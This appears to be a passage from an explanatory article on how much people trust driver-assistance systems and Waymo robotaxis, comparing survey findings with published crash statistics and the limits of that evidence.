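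People who don't own such cars can be mistaken too. AAA's January 2023 survey found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive unsupervised, and nearly one in ten drivers believed they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep, Automotive Fleet reports. AAA wants carmakers to use consistent names. But the question about these systems grouped Autopilot with ProPILOT and Pilot Assist, so we can't tell from the answers which names mislead people. A better test would describe one system to everyone and randomly vary only its name.

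Using a system doesn't always correct a mistaken belief about it. Autopilot and Super Cruise stop centring the car when the driver steers, while ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise stay on. Most owners assumed theirs stayed on, whichever system they had, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

### Why over-trust is more dangerous for a driver

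With driver assistance, the driver's attention helps keep the car safe. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000. She will crash about once in a million miles. If she grows complacent and misses one mistake in 100, she will crash about once in 100,000 miles in the same car.

Improving the system may not make up for this. If it now makes a mistake only every 5,000 miles, the complacent driver will crash once every 500,000 miles, still twice as often as the attentive driver with the worse system.

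A robotaxi passenger who falls asleep or looks at her phone doesn't make a crash more likely, because the car doesn't rely on her to watch the road. But if she overestimates its safety, she may take a risk she would otherwise have refused.

A robotaxi passenger who trusts the vehicle too much may not wear a seat belt, which can make a crash worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 33 crashes involving occupied Waymo vehicles, and in five of them someone in the Waymo was unbelted. Over-trust need not be the reason, since people skip seat belts in ordinary taxis too. A pedestrian who is sure that a robotaxi will stop may step out in front of it. A city may also license one company's cars based on another company's record, which would endanger people who never decided to trust either company.

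### Waymo's crash record

Under-trust matters when the vehicle people avoid is safer than the one they use instead. Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that publishes enough data to check whether its cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is the 82% reduction that Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo counts every injury crash, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt.

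Waymo bases the human rate on police reports and local mileage. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS did their own analysis of Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. The companies' crash reports included many trivial bumps, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept doubtful cases, which raised Waymo's crash count, and did not add unreported crashes to the human total.

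| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Fewer injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Fewer crashes that a person would report to the police | – | 68% |
| Fewer crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | – |
| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, Waymo / humans | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.31 / 1.27 |

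The close agreement on injury crashes is reassuring, but the two analyses overlap, and both rely on Waymo's own mileage. The result from Teoh and colleagues is based on only 14 injury crashes, with an uncertainty range of 68% to 89%. In seven other crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt. Even if someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 72% below the human rate.

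The San Francisco row shows how much the size of the benefit depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Waymo's benchmark there is more than five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. It reflects the busy streets where Waymo's cars mostly drive and includes unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues' benchmark covers a much wider area, including Oakland, where driving conditions may be quite different. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer, but the 90% reduction it gives for San Francisco depends heavily on getting those adjustments right. Waymo does much better than human drivers on either benchmark.

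### What the record leaves out

The results apply only to Waymo. Among crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, Teoh and colleagues counted 89 involving Waymo vehicles, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. These counts don't show whether the other companies' cars were safer or less safe than Waymo's, because without knowing how far they drove, it is "impossible to know how common it is for their vehicles to crash" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

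Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it can't show whether California was right to bar the cars from freeways in November.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one fatal crash in its first 50 million miles. It had none, but an equally dangerous driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would mean about six fatal crashes. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

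Even a much longer record might not reveal the risk of a rare failure that affects the whole fleet. Unlike a drowsy driver, who crashes one car, a bad software update could cause the same mistake in thousands. Waymo pools crash data across software versions, so the average is weak evidence of how safe the next release will be. Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during San Francisco's blackout.

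Part of the reduction in injuries comes from Waymo's cars sometimes having no occupants to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, 31 involved a vehicle with nobody inside. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its own airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, so empty cars can't explain most of its advantage.

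People also disagree about whether human drivers are the right comparison. A state road-safety association complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect the vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard". Both can be right. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a low standard to set for a machine, but a robotaxi may replace some of the trips those drivers make now.

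### Trust that followed the evidence

If trust followed the evidence, people would trust some systems much more than others, and for many they would say they didn't know.

| System | Evidence on crashes | Reasonable attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Prevents about half of crashes into the car ahead | Welcome it, and drive as usual |
| Lane centring with adaptive cruise control | Little sign that it prevents crashes | Use it for comfort, and keep watching |
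| Waymo on city streets | About 80% fewer injury crashes | Expect it to be safer than an average driver there |
| Waymo on freeways or in snow | Too few miles | Reserve judgement |
| Other companies' robotaxis | Crash counts without mileage | Ask for the mileage |

The second row draws on IIHS (2024), whose president compared such systems to power windows and heated seats. Yet the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety recorded a trend towards driver assistance and away from robotaxis. The crash evidence would support roughly the opposite trend, at least for Waymo.

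Not everyone who fears self-driving vehicles trusts them too little. AAA asks whether people would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, without specifying a company or a road. "Unsure" is a sensible answer, and fear is a feeling rather than an estimate of risk. YouGov's May 2026 poll is better evidence of under-trust. Most people in it thought an average driver was safer than a driverless car, although some of them may have been thinking of Tesla.

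Under-trust also does little harm to any one person. By Waymo's figures, someone who travels 1,000 miles a year with an average human driver instead of Waymo would be involved in one extra injury crash about every 320 years. In a city of a million such people, that adds up to about 3,100 extra involvements a year. A city therefore has more reason than any one resident to care whether public trust matches the vehicles' safety record.

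### Learning to tell systems apart

Riding in a robotaxi can teach people how it behaves, but not how often it crashes. A person who takes 100 five-mile trips has about a 0.2% chance of being in an injury crash at the rate for human drivers, and about a 0.03% chance at Waymo's rate. Almost no one would be in an injury crash in either case, so riding would build about the same trust in a vehicle five times as dangerous.

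Published crash rates would help more, because passengers could compare companies before booking. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants the government to require every company to disclose its mileage, and that Waymo supports better reporting.

Owners of cars with driver assistance need to know the limits of their particular car. Mason and colleagues recommend quick-start guides and information from dealers about each vehicle, but say researchers still need to work out the best form and timing. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked a panel of experts about four ideas: a booklet, a video to watch while parked, a demonstration by a person in the car, and interactive training on the road. The panel's opinions don't show how well these ideas would work with drivers.

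Training may not be enough, because people can know they should watch the road and still stop watching. Cameras that check where a driver is looking address the behaviour directly. Once researchers had explained the purpose of locking inattentive drivers out of the system, most owners in IIHS's 2022 survey agreed that it would make them feel safer.

Researchers could test whether a lesson or a ride improves calibration by asking people, before and after, how safe it would be to fall asleep in a Waymo on a city street and in their own car with lane keeping on. If both ratings rose, the lesson or ride would have increased trust but also made some drivers more dangerous.
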